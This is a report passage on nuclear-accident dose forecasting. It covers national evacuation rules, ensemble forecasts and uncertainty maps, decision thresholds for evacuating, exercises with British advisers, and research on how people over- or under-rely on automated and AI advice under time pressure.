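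In the United States, wind direction can determine who evacuates first. *Review of NUREG-0654, Supplement 3* (Jones, Bixler and colleagues, 2007) examined guidance that the NRC had issued in 1996. In a severe accident, the plant operator was to recommend evacuating everyone within two miles and people up to five miles downwind. State or local officials then decided. Plant staff can measure the wind on site, so they can make this first recommendation without a dispersion model. They can later use dose projections to recommend evacuating a larger area.

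The study supports part of Japan's approach. Jones and colleagues found that for a large, fast and short release, evacuation was better only if people could finish it in less than about four hours. Otherwise, they would receive less radiation by sheltering until the plume had passed and then leaving. But the benefit of sheltering first shrank quickly if the later evacuation went badly, so officials needed to track the plume and tell people as soon as it was safe to go. Randy Sullivan, who later defended the NRC's 50-mile advice, led this project for the agency. The NRC revised the guidance in 2011 to give sheltering a larger role.

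France relies more on dose forecasts than Japan does. In a fast accident, residents closest to the plant take shelter automatically, because there is no time to forecast doses. In a slower one, specialists at the national nuclear safety authority estimate the likely release and project the doses. The prefect, who represents the national government in the area, decides what to do. The reference levels are 10 mSv for sheltering and 50 mSv for evacuation, with 50 mSv to the thyroid for iodine tablets.

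Germany's federal radiation protection office runs RODOS, the European system developed after Chernobyl. Federal specialists use its results to prepare a shared assessment for the states, whose disaster authorities decide on sheltering, evacuation and iodine tablets. These authorities plan for sheltering if people outdoors could receive 10 mSv within seven days, and for evacuation if they could receive 100 mSv in that time. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023 but keeps the system, partly because neighbouring countries still operate theirs.

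Like SPEEDI's operators, French and German specialists lack a known source term, so their projected doses are only as accurate as their estimate of the release. But a French prefect or a German state official receives the forecast from a national body whose job is to produce it, and can ask that body how reliable it is. A Japanese governor who wanted a forecast would first have to find a modeller to produce one.

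## Showing decision-makers an uncertain forecast: methods and tests since 2011

Since 2011, forecasters have increasingly used ensemble forecasts to help officials judge how reliable a dose forecast is and decide what to do. An ensemble forecast combines many model runs with varied inputs to estimate how likely each outcome is. The National Academies had already recommended the method for American emergency responders in 2003. Researchers have since applied it to the Fukushima accident and tested ways of showing uncertain forecasts to officials.

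### Counting the runs

A weather service runs its model several times from slightly different starting conditions to produce perhaps ten plausible forecasts of wind and rain. Forecasters then choose several possible start times and sizes for the release, and run the dispersion model on every combination. Ten weather forecasts, three start times and three release sizes make 90 runs. At each point on the map, the forecasters count the runs in which the dose exceeds a criterion. If the dose in a town exceeds 100 mSv in 18 of the 90 runs, the map shows 20% there.

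The same runs can serve several decisions. For an exercise on an imaginary accident at the Dampierre plant in France, Durand (2021) mapped the probability of a dose above 50 mSv, the French reference level for evacuation. Another map showed the probability that caesium-137 on the ground would exceed 37,000 Bq per square metre, and the area planted with cereals.

Much of the European work came from *CONFIDENCE*, a research project on uncertainty in nuclear emergencies that began in January 2017 with 31 partners from 18 countries. In *Uncertainty propagation in atmospheric dispersion models for radiological emergencies*, one of its teams (Korsakissok, Périllat and colleagues, 2020) simulated a four-hour release at Borssele. The release could start up to six hours early or late and be a third or three times the central estimate. On a day with a steady wind, varying only the weather gave a compact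 area where nearly every run exceeded the contamination threshold. When the team also varied the release, some plumes went north-east, and the map showed lower probabilities over a larger area. An official could easily mistake the larger area for worse contamination, although it mostly reflected uncertainty about when the release would start.

The team also applied ensembles to the Fukushima accident, covering 14 to 16 March 2011. It combined a three-day ensemble weather forecast with nine published estimates of the release. Even years after the accident, these estimates differed by a factor of seven for caesium-137 (3.1 to 21.4 × 10¹⁵ Bq) and a factor of nine for iodine-131 (46 to 400 × 10¹⁵ Bq). Six groups ran their own models on these inputs.

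In Fukushima City, 58 kilometres north-west of the plant, the readings fell within the range of every ensemble, but the range was very wide. The highest caesium-137 concentration measured there was about 30 Bq per cubic metre, while some runs gave several hundred and a few gave up to 1,000. The middle half of the runs generally covered the measured concentrations but underestimated the dose rates. The ensembles were good at predicting when the dose rate rose, which depended on light rain that single forecasts often get wrong.

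All nine release estimates drew partly on radiation readings from the accident itself. Forecasters making an ensemble on 14 March 2011 would have had to guess the release, so their range would probably have been even wider.

*Ensemble dispersion simulation of the radioactive aerosol*, another study of Fukushima, compares 20 ensemble runs with a single forecast. The measured caesium-137 concentration rose sharply at four in the morning and passed 400 Bq per cubic metre. The single forecast put the peak two hours late and 100 Bq per cubic metre too low. Some ensemble runs got both the timing and the concentration right, and others did worse than the single forecast. Nobody could have known beforehand which runs to believe, but people could have seen from the range of arrival times that the peak might come two hours earlier than the single forecast predicted.

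Officials cannot simply protect everyone whom any run of an ensemble forecast puts at risk. *Dispersion of aerosol particles in the free atmosphere using ensemble forecasts* compares 50 runs with a single forecast for a hypothetical release in the air above Fukushima. The area where at least one run exceeded the threshold was five to ten times as large as in the single forecast. *Using meteorological ensembles for atmospheric dispersion modelling of the Fukushima accident* (Korsakissok, 2016) describes a simpler method used by French specialists. They widen the zone around a single forecast to allow for errors, and extend it to a full circle if the uncertainty is large. Korsakissok claims that no model predicted the contamination north-west of Fukushima Daiichi, but overlooks SPEEDI's forecast of 15 March.

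Ensembles can also be too slow for an emergency. According to *Operationalising an ensemble approach in the description of uncertainty* (2020), the CONFIDENCE calculations took from several hours to a few tens of hours, while an emergency team needs a result within an hour. The project therefore looked for ways to use fewer or faster runs.

The percentages also need to be calibrated, meaning that about a fifth of the places given a 20% probability should turn out to exceed the threshold. At Britain's Met Office, Jones, Leadbetter and Hort tested this by simulating an imaginary nuclear release twice a day for four months, then repeating each simulation with the weather that actually occurred. The probabilities were reasonably well calibrated but somewhat overconfident, with too many close to 0 or 100%. Forecasters can check their wind forecasts this way every day, but severe accidents are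 too rare to check the probabilities given to different release sizes.

### How likely is likely enough

Suppose that acting costs C, that failing to act when it was needed costs L, and that p is the probability that it will be needed. Anyone who acts pays C whatever happens. Anyone who waits pays L with probability p, or p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

p > C / L

This threshold can differ between people in the same place. For example, a family with a car might live next to a hospital in the town with a 20% chance of exceeding 100 mSv. The table gives C and L in days of life expectancy lost per person. The family's figures and the hospital's 8 days are illustrative. The other figures come from Murakami's study of three nursing homes in Minamisoma, divided by their 375 residents and staff.

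| | Cost of leaving (C) | Loss from staying if the dose arrives (L) | Leave if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family with a car | 0.6 days | 30 days | 2% |
| Hospital with nurses on the buses but no beds arranged | 8 days | 15.5 days | About 50% |
| Hospital evacuated as the nursing homes were in 2011 | 29 days | 15.5 days | Never |
| Hospital with a carefully prepared evacuation | 0.07 days | 15.5 days | 0.5% |

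At 20%, the family should leave. The hospital should keep its patients indoors unless it has already prepared to move them. But its managers should start looking for ambulances and beds immediately, because doing so causes little harm if the plume goes elsewhere and makes a later evacuation much less harmful.

The rule assumes that leaving prevents the whole loss. If leaving would prevent only half the loss on average, because the plume might catch the family on the road, their threshold doubles to 4%.

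People also disagree about what belongs in C and L. Measuring in days of life expectancy leaves out fear, lost income and unusable farmland. Stein (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Decision Framework for Risk-Based Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Planning*, modelled protective actions around the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. With transport risks counted as well as radiation, many common strategies created more risk than doing nothing. A planner who counted only radiation would have put C close to zero and moved people at almost any probability.

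Officials may also weigh the consequences for themselves. A governor who expects more blame for one missed plume than for several needless evacuations will act at a lower probability than residents might choose. Agreeing on thresholds in advance would at least make such choices visible. *High-resolution impact-based early warning system for riverine flooding* notes that flood managers often have to set their own thresholds where no agency has defined them.

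The probability may be mostly guesswork. Suppose all 18 runs above 100 mSv came from the 30 with the largest release. By counting every run equally, the forecasters have given that release a one-in-three chance. If reactor specialists put its chance at 2%, the town's probability falls from 20% to 1.2%, below even the family's threshold, although the weather and the dispersion model haven't changed.

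*Presenting Uncertain Information in Radiological Emergencies* (French, Argyris and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that Carter and French proposed in 2003 for calculating the probability that a dose will exceed a criterion. Specialists take a single dose forecast, estimate how far wrong it could be, and assume that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. In the earlier plume example, the forecast thyroid dose was 19 mSv and the criterion was 50 mSv. The probability of exceeding the criterion is 20% if the standard deviation is a factor of about three, 34% if it is a factor of ten, and 39% if it is a factor of about thirty. This shows another difficulty, because the less the specialists trust a reassuring forecast, the more likely a dangerous dose appears. Carter and French failed to convince meteorologists that the method was practical or useful.

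### Two exercises with British advisers

French and colleagues decided that British advisers would have no time to produce probabilities in an emergency, and tried scenarios instead. They ran exercises in September 2014 and November 2015 with people from about a dozen departments and agencies who might serve on SAGE, the scientific group that advises the British government's crisis committee.

In the first exercise, participants followed an accident at an imaginary reactor on the south coast as measurements and forecasts came in. They wanted a reasonable worst case, like the one John Beddington had described to Britons in Tokyo in 2011, but disagreed about what the term meant. Some wanted an upper limit that nobody would have to raise later, while others objected that a reasonable worst case is by definition not the worst possible.

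The second exercise had 13 players, five of whom had missed the first. About 10¹⁴ Bq of iodine-131 had escaped from another imaginary reactor. A second release might bring another 10¹⁶ or 4 × 10¹⁶ Bq, and a weather front might change the wind. The researchers presented four scenarios and gave the players an hour to prepare their advice.

The scenarios widened the discussion, but the players soon dropped two of them and treated the largest as the reasonable worst case, despite a protest that the forecasters had not designed it as one. They hardly discussed farming, although they had heard that the accident could affect a large share of the country's dairy and arable production.

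The players also had trouble with a simple probability. The chance of a second release was about 10%, and a second release was equally likely to be large or very large, so the chance of a very large one was 5%. For much of the discussion, the players seemed to think it was much higher. When one of them pointed this out, the group decided that it didn't matter because they were planning for the worst anyway. But the probability would matter to the hospital with no beds arranged, because it should stay put at 5% and leave if the probability is well above 50%.

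Many players asked for standard verbal labels for likelihood, but they understood the word "credible" differently. French and colleagues advised SAGE against adopting such labels unless the whole government used them every day.

The two exercises were small, used different accidents and had no comparison group, and the researchers were judging their own proposal. The results therefore cannot show that four scenarios lead to better decisions than one. But the players were the kind of people who would do the job in a real accident, and they made these mistakes with a chief scientist chairing.

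### What officials made of the maps

Maps of uncertainty can also overwhelm people. Nordic researchers mapped their Fukushima ensemble at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 90th-percentile map shows, for each place, the value that only a tenth of the runs exceed. In 2016 slides for the Nordic research programme NKS, they conceded that this was probably not making life easier for decision-makers.

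CONFIDENCE asked officials and others what they thought of such maps. Nagy, Perko and colleagues tried out five designs showing where people might need to shelter (*Uncertainty visualization using maps for nuclear and radiological emergencies*, 2020). Some used separate maps for different percentiles, and others showed bands of likelihood in colours or shades of grey.

| Setting | Participants | Method |
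|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 21 decision-makers | Workshop |
| NERIS meeting, 2019 | 19 experts and decision-makers | Workshop |
| Spain | 3 expert decision-makers | Interviews |
| RICOMET conference, 2018 | 53 experts | Discussion after a talk |
| Greece | 15 students | Workshop |
| Norway and Sweden | 38 students | Discussion during lectures |

Even the experts could not say which design they preferred, because they thought it depended on the task. The researchers collected comments but did not report testing whether anyone read the maps correctly. More than a third of the participants were students.

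Observers attended 11 national exercises in six European countries and one international exercise, where staff used ordinary radiation maps. Some staff could not tell whether a map showed a release in progress or a prediction. Maps lacked legends, gave the same quantity in different units, or used colours unrelated to the level of danger. One expert group emailed its maps to decision-makers and got back a long list of questions. If probabilities were added, many officials would therefore be learning to read them on a type of map they already found confusing.

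Good design can help decision-makers use uncertain forecasts. Nagy and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which Leitner and Buttenfield found that people made more correct decisions, without taking longer, when a map showed how certain its information was. Other experiments supported putting the data and the uncertainty on the same map. Nagy and colleagues recommend using at most five levels of uncertainty and training people before an emergency.

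They also propose grading each forecast with a colour and a letter, like the Nutri-Score labels on French food. A single grade is quick to read, but it would combine uncertainty about the weather with uncertainty about the release. An official choosing a road may be able to use a forecast if the wind direction is reliable, even when the release is unknown. A poor overall grade could lead them to discard that forecast.

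Recent work has produced more tools than tests with officials. At a conference, Carion (2025) presented dispersion runs based on a 50-member weather ensemble. *The decision uncertainty toolkit* (Wiggins, Varughese and colleagues, 2025) presents measures and charts for public health crises, with a focus on "decision risk", the risk of choosing a policy that doesn't achieve its aim. PREDICT, a European project on nuclear detonations, planned a workshop with emergency responders for May 2026 to help develop its public advice, according to slides from NERIS (2025).

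In the United States, the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, an association of state and local radiation officials, asked for guidance on the subject from the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), which publishes advice on radiation safety. NCRP's *SC 3-4*, a project page, describes a planned report that would catalogue the uncertainties in emergency calculations and develop ways of explaining them to decision-makers. The report's committee includes John Nasstrom of Livermore's forecasting centre, Wolfgang Raskob, who worked on the CONFIDENCE maps, and Stephen Musolino, who went to Japan with the American monitoring team in 2011. In June 2025, the report was still a proposal in need of funding.

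### Ruthenium in 2017 and Zaporizhzhia since 2022

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel, but no country reported an accident. To locate the source, forecasters ran their models for many possible places and times of release and looked for the combinations that best fitted the readings. By November, the French radiation safety institute IRSN estimated that the release was 1 to 3 × 10¹⁴ Bq and most likely came from between the Volga and the Urals. Olivier Masson and colleagues, who compiled the European measurements, also pointed to the southern Urals in 2019. Russia denied that its Mayak reprocessing plant there was responsible.

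The danger to the rest of Europe was negligible. The highest concentrations were around 0.15 Bq per cubic metre, and an adult breathing such air for a whole day would receive less than a microsievert. IRSN estimated that people within a few kilometres of such a release would have needed protection, but forecasters located the source weeks too late for that.

IRSN published a map coloured to show where the release might have come from. At a glance, it looked much like a map of where the material had gone. French and colleagues warn that people can easily confuse a map of probabilities with a map of a plume.

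Forecasters have had to assume a hypothetical release at Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian forces seized in March 2022. That August, after shelling at the site, Russia's defence ministry presented a map showing contamination spreading to Poland, Slovakia and Germany. Ukraine's Hydrometeorological Institute published its own simulations. Like the NRC's runs in 2011, such maps show scenarios without giving their probability.

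Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection reported that air from Ukraine reaches Germany in only about 17% of weather situations. This frequency is more useful than one day's map, but people could misread it in the same way the British players misread their probability. If the chance of a serious release in a given year were 1%, the chance of one reaching Germany that year would be about 0.17%.

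These maps can also go out of date. The last operating reactor at Zaporizhzhia stopped producing power in September 2022, and within three months almost all the iodine-131 in its fuel had decayed. Anyone who then reused a map from August to plan the distribution of iodine tablets would have repeated the NRC's mistake with Fukushima's Unit 4 pool.

### Whether uncertainty causes panic or costs trust

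Officials in 2011 feared that forecasts based on assumed releases would confuse people. Sociologists studying disasters since the 1950s, including Enrico Quarantelli, have found that people seldom panic, in the sense of fleeing without regard for others. More people do sometimes leave than officials advise, as at Three Mile Island. But the advice there had been contradictory, so the departures are weak evidence of how people respond to a clear statement of uncertainty.

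Experiments give some support for telling decision-makers how uncertain a forecast is. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) had volunteers decide whether to pay for salting roads before a possible frost. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. They were also more willing to keep acting on the forecasts when these became less accurate. However, the stakes were far lower than in a nuclear accident, and the volunteers were not frightened.

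Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested how people respond when told that facts such as unemployment figures are uncertain. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure, and saying only in words that it was uncertain lowered trust more.

False alarms may do more harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, presumably because many people there had stopped responding. Officials who order an evacuation whenever any ensemble run looks dangerous risk the same result, though nuclear emergencies are so rare that few people will experience a series of false alarms.

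Trust matters because official advice only helps if people follow it. *Radiation cognition, government trust and their potential influencing factors* reports a survey of people living within 30 kilometres of China's Qinshan plant. Of those who said they would follow the government's evacuation arrangements, 68% gave trust in the government as their main reason. The survey did not test how respondents would react to an uncertain warning. Better graphics may not make much difference to compliance. In *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, adding a graphic to a written warning did not significantly change people's intention to evacuate.

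### What a forecast display should carry

French and colleagues think that 25 to 40% of the experts sent to advise the British government in a real accident might be inexperienced. A display therefore has to make sense to someone who has never used one under pressure.

| Item | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| A title stating whether the map shows measurements, a forecast or an imagined case | Staff in European exercises could not tell a release in progress from a predicted one |
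| The assumed release, who chose it and how likely they think it is | Changing the odds of the largest release cut the probability in the 90-run example from 20% to 1.2% |
| Separate ratings for the wind direction and the amount released | SPEEDI's directions were often usable when its doses were not |
| A range of arrival times | A single forecast for Fukushima put the caesium peak two hours late |
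| The overall probability as a number, with any "if" already multiplied in | British players treated a 5% chance as much higher, and had no shared meaning for "credible" |
| A likely case and a mild case beside the worst | Four scenarios widened the British discussion, although the players still settled on the largest |
| Effects on hospitals and farms, with a threshold for action for each | The hospital and the family should leave at different probabilities, and British players hardly discussed farming |
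| The time of the next update and which questions it should settle | British players asked for a timeline of when they would know more |
| The same units, colours and map scale throughout | Observers in Europe and Britain saw people struggle to compare maps |

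## How people weigh automated advice under time pressure

Even when a forecast is displayed clearly, officials must decide how far to rely on it. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley described two main errors. Misuse is relying on automation so much that people stop checking it, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They attributed much disuse to false alarms, which are more common when designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose one check in a thousand involves a real fault, and an alarm catches 99% of real faults but also goes off in 1% of normal checks. It will give about ten false alarms for every true one, and people will learn to ignore it.

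In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See describe how people could avoid both misuse and disuse of automation if their trust were calibrated, meaning that it matched what the automation can do. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

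Lee and See add that people should judge separately how far to trust each function of a system, and adjust that trust when circumstances change what the system can do. When plant data stopped reaching ERSS on 11 March 2011, a well-informed official would have stopped trusting SPEEDI's dose estimates but kept trusting its wind directions about as much as before.

Many researchers now judge reliance case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The definition works when each case has a right answer that researchers can check, but it suits evacuation less well. A family that leaves because of a 20% chance of a dangerous dose has not made a mistake if the plume goes elsewhere.

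### Experiments with opposite results

In a classic study of misuse, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task. All had instruments that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was usually right. When it failed to report a problem, students who had it responded to the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Both errors are forms of automation bias, which means accepting automated advice without adequate checking.

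In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still missed problems that the aid had not reported.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their first experiment, volunteers predicted how well business students would do and could earn money for accuracy. They had to choose whether to bet on their own predictions or a statistical model's. About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model at work chose it. Only about a quarter of those who had watched it make predictions, including some wrong ones, chose it, although it was more accurate than they were.

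Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often prefer a computer's advice to another person's. In one experiment, volunteers guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone received the same number, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each volunteer moved towards the advice:

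weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 20, is advised 60 and settles on 40 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and other people's advice a weight of 0.30.

The two findings are compatible. Logg's volunteers had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and the people in Dietvorst's experiment who had not seen the model make one mostly chose it too. Logg's volunteers could also blend the advice with their own guess, while Dietvorst's had to choose one or the other. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. It was also weaker among national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work. They gave the advice less weight than members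 of the public did, which made their estimates less accurate.

An experienced official who has a view of their own and has seen an automated system fail is therefore more likely to reject its advice than someone new to the job who has no estimate of their own. Emergency managers seem wary of AI for now. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that most participants in a series of American workshops were cautious about it. But what people say in a workshop is weak evidence of what they would do if they had an hour to decide.

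### What haste does to reliance

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how a deadline affected 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The estimates came from a real AI model and were accurate for about half of the images and far off for the rest.

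| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The experts relied on the AI somewhat more when hurried. Wrong advice did not mislead them more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. With only 19 such cases in each condition, the difference in error size could be partly chance. The reliance score also counts any change between the two rounds, even one away from the AI's estimate, so ordinary inconsistency inflates it. A separate regression that accounts for the direction of the change gave a similar result, with the weight on the AI's estimate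 rising from 0.41 to 0.48.

The AI reduced the average error in experts' estimates of the proportion of tumour cells, but it was less helpful for judging whether a sample met the 25% minimum that laboratories need for one kind of DNA test. In 67 cases, an expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and replaced a correct one with a wrong one 38 times. A dose forecast could similarly improve officials' estimates on average while pushing some estimates to the wrong side of an evacuation criterion.

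Other research on deadlines is mixed. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which hurried people relied more on automation and another in which they relied less. The effect probably depends on how long it takes to consult the system and how hard the task is without it.

People who are short of time can also be right to rely more on a computer. In *The PERFORM Study*, a time limit cut trainee doctors' accuracy on obstetrics and gynaecology questions from 73.2% to 49.6%, while the accuracy of language models fell only from 76.9% to 67.5%. The models' lead grew from about 4 percentage points to 18, so a trainee would have had more reason to accept the computer's answer under the time limit. This reasoning depends on the computer losing less accuracy than the person. In the first hours of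 a nuclear accident, a forecasting system may lack the data it needs most while its users are short of time.

Wrong AI advice can mislead even people trained to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those who received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, using a newer, better model than GPT-4o would not have changed the test. Both groups had the same deadline, so the trial does not show how much time pressure contributed to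 the lower scores.

These experiments tested doctors, who, like emergency officials, make consequential decisions with incomplete information. But the doctors worked alone on familiar tasks for seconds or minutes, while officials in 2011 worked in groups for days, with failing telephones, on a kind of accident none of them had handled before. The effects may run in the same direction among officials, but the percentages should not carry over.

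### Explanations, confidence scores and a first judgement

Explaining automated advice can make people more likely to accept it when it is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested AI suggestions on tutors and online volunteers. Adding written reasoning had this effect, while highlighting the relevant text made no significant difference. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians who received explanations agreed with the AI 86% of the time on average, and often agreed when it was wrong.

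A fluent explanation can persuade people even when the advice is wrong. Users gain more from a statement they can check. If officials read that a forecast assumes a release of 10¹⁸ Bq of iodine, they can ask the plant whether anything like that has happened, whereas a paragraph on how the model handles turbulence doesn't help them check the forecast.

Confidence scores have a better record, though a limited one. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), earlier research found that they helped people match their trust to a model's accuracy but did not, on their own, improve the decisions people made with it. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, describes a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI indicated high certainty. The review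 also cites a study in which people agreed more with advice phrased as an instruction than with a neutral description. An instruction to evacuate may therefore get more agreement than a stated 60% chance of exceeding the criterion, even when both come from the same calculation.

Another option is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so the procedure reduced reliance without better matching trust to accuracy. It could still be useful in an emergency centre, because if staff recorded their judgement before the map arrived, agreement between the two would count as evidence.

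Experience protects people unevenly against misjudging automated advice. In Rosbach's study, the more experienced experts relied less on the AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors with at least 11 years' experience were less likely than medical students both to follow wrong advice and to reject correct advice. However, among the ten clinicians who received explanations, the more experienced ones agreed with the AI more often.

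The clearest improvement came from practice with feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 online volunteers judge 50 times whether an AI's answer was correct, using only the AI's stated confidence, and showed them the right answer after each attempt. With an overconfident AI, volunteers were right 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. People can therefore learn to discount an AI's stated confidence if it is consistently too high. Volunteers had more trouble when the researchers reversed the scale so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group failed to learn the pattern.

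### Why rare emergencies are the hard case

The volunteers got 50 corrections in about nine minutes. An official who attended one national drill a year would need 50 years to get as many. Severe accidents offer even less practice, and officials may never learn whether a forecast was right, because monitoring posts fail or the people it concerned have already left. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) uses the term "swift trust" for trust that people must form quickly, often without knowing how a system has performed, and describes it as fragile.

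Weather forecasters show how professionals build trust in automated guidance when they have more opportunity to do so. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service about new AI tools for predicting hail and types of storm. At least half considered it essential to know a tool's inputs, how its predictions had compared with observations, and how it fails. Most wanted to examine its predictions for past cases while learning to use it. One would not believe a model until they had tried it several times. Forecasters had little time during major storms to study how a tool worked, so some tested new tools on a storm after it had passed to see whether they would have helped.

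A nuclear emergency team can do much of this in advance, but only if its drills resemble real emergencies. Suppose a system predicts whether the dose in a town will exceed the evacuation criterion. In drills it is right 90% of the time, both when the town is in danger and when it is not. Officials initially put the chance of danger at 20%. In 100 such situations, the town is in danger in 20, and the system warns officials in 18 of those. It also gives a false warning in 8 of the other 80. A warning therefore raises the chance of danger to 18 in 26, or 69%.

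During an emergency, data on the radioactive release are missing, so staff enter a very large release to be safe. The forecasting system then gives a warning regardless of what is happening at the plant.

| What the system predicts | Chance of danger with release data, as in the drills | Chance of danger with an assumed large release |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above the criterion | 69% | 20% |
| Dose below the criterion | 3% | The system never predicts this |

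The warning looks the same in both situations, but without release data officials learn nothing new from it. The hospital with no beds arranged should move its patients only if the chance of danger exceeds about 50%, but managers who still trusted the 90% figure would put them on buses. Discarding the whole forecast would also be a mistake, because the system should still predict the wind direction about as well as it did in drills.

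Officials can learn how reliable the system is without release data only by practising with the data feed cut off. To be 95% sure that it was right at least 90% of the time, they would need 29 correct predictions in a row, which would take 29 years at one drill a year. Modellers can test the system much faster by replaying past weather with invented releases. Officials can then use the drills to practise deciding what to do with a map that doesn't show real doses, before they face one in an emergency.

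Drills in which everything works can do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when it was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment does not show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors.

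Japan's national drills resembled those first ten mammograms because the forecast always arrived complete. Unlike the radiologists, who could not see that a suggestion was wrong, the officials in 2011 could see that the doses were missing, and most of them set the maps aside.

### Psychology and institutions in the nuclear cases

There is no sign that anyone showed a SPEEDI forecast to most of the ministers who drew the evacuation zones in March 2011, so we cannot say that they distrusted the forecasts. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists failing to recognise that an automated option exists as a cause of disuse, separate from misjudging how useful it is. The failure here was institutional, and better calibrated trust among ministers would not have helped.

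Psychology is more useful for explaining how specialists in the ministry and agencies responded to the hourly maps they received. They rejected the maps entirely because the doses shown were meaningless. Lee and See would expect this of people who trust or distrust a system as a whole instead of judging each function separately. But the specialists' instructions could also have led them to act this way, since the 2008 guideline recommended such maps for planning measurements.

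The prefecture's monitoring staff used the same kind of map on the first night, so general distrust of computer forecasts cannot be the whole explanation. The map suited their task, and a guideline called for its use. Haste explains even less, because the agencies had the maps for more than six weeks before they published them all.

Fear of blame may connect the two kinds of explanation. In an experiment with 322 Chinese emergency officials, Zhong and Xu found that the officials were much more willing to adopt AI recommendations that matched their own way of reasoning. The researchers think this is because such advice gives officials a rationale they can defend if someone later blames them. A Japanese official in 2011 could have defended an order based on a measured dose or a circle around the plant more easily than one based on a map of a hypothetical release. This explanation is plausible,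 but no inquiry established that fear of blame was the reason, and the experiment measured willingness to adopt advice, not conduct in an accident.

Automation bias poorly describes the two American episodes. The figure behind the 1979 evacuation advice came from one man's arithmetic, and the NRC staff behind the 50-mile recommendation chose RASCAL's inputs themselves. People who saw only the printouts may have trusted them too much because they came from a computer, but nobody has shown that they would have questioned a handwritten estimate more closely.

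The term "algorithm aversion" only loosely fits Japan's 2014 decision to stop using SPEEDI for protective actions. The decision did follow a very public failure, but Dietvorst's volunteers rejected a model that was more accurate than they were, whereas nobody has shown that forecasts would produce better first orders than the plant conditions the NRA now relies on. The NRA also gave a reasoned argument about the timing of releases. The term fits better when people have to choose an evacuation route without a forecast.

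## AI in nuclear emergency forecasting and who may act on its advice

As of late 2026, the weather forecast is the only part of a nuclear dose forecast that AI clearly helps to produce every day. Machine-learned substitutes for dispersion models, AI estimates of the source term and language-model assistants for emergency staff all appear to be at the research stage. AI is not much further along inside nuclear plants, where the IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) describes its adoption as "nascent", with pilot projects and limited deployment.

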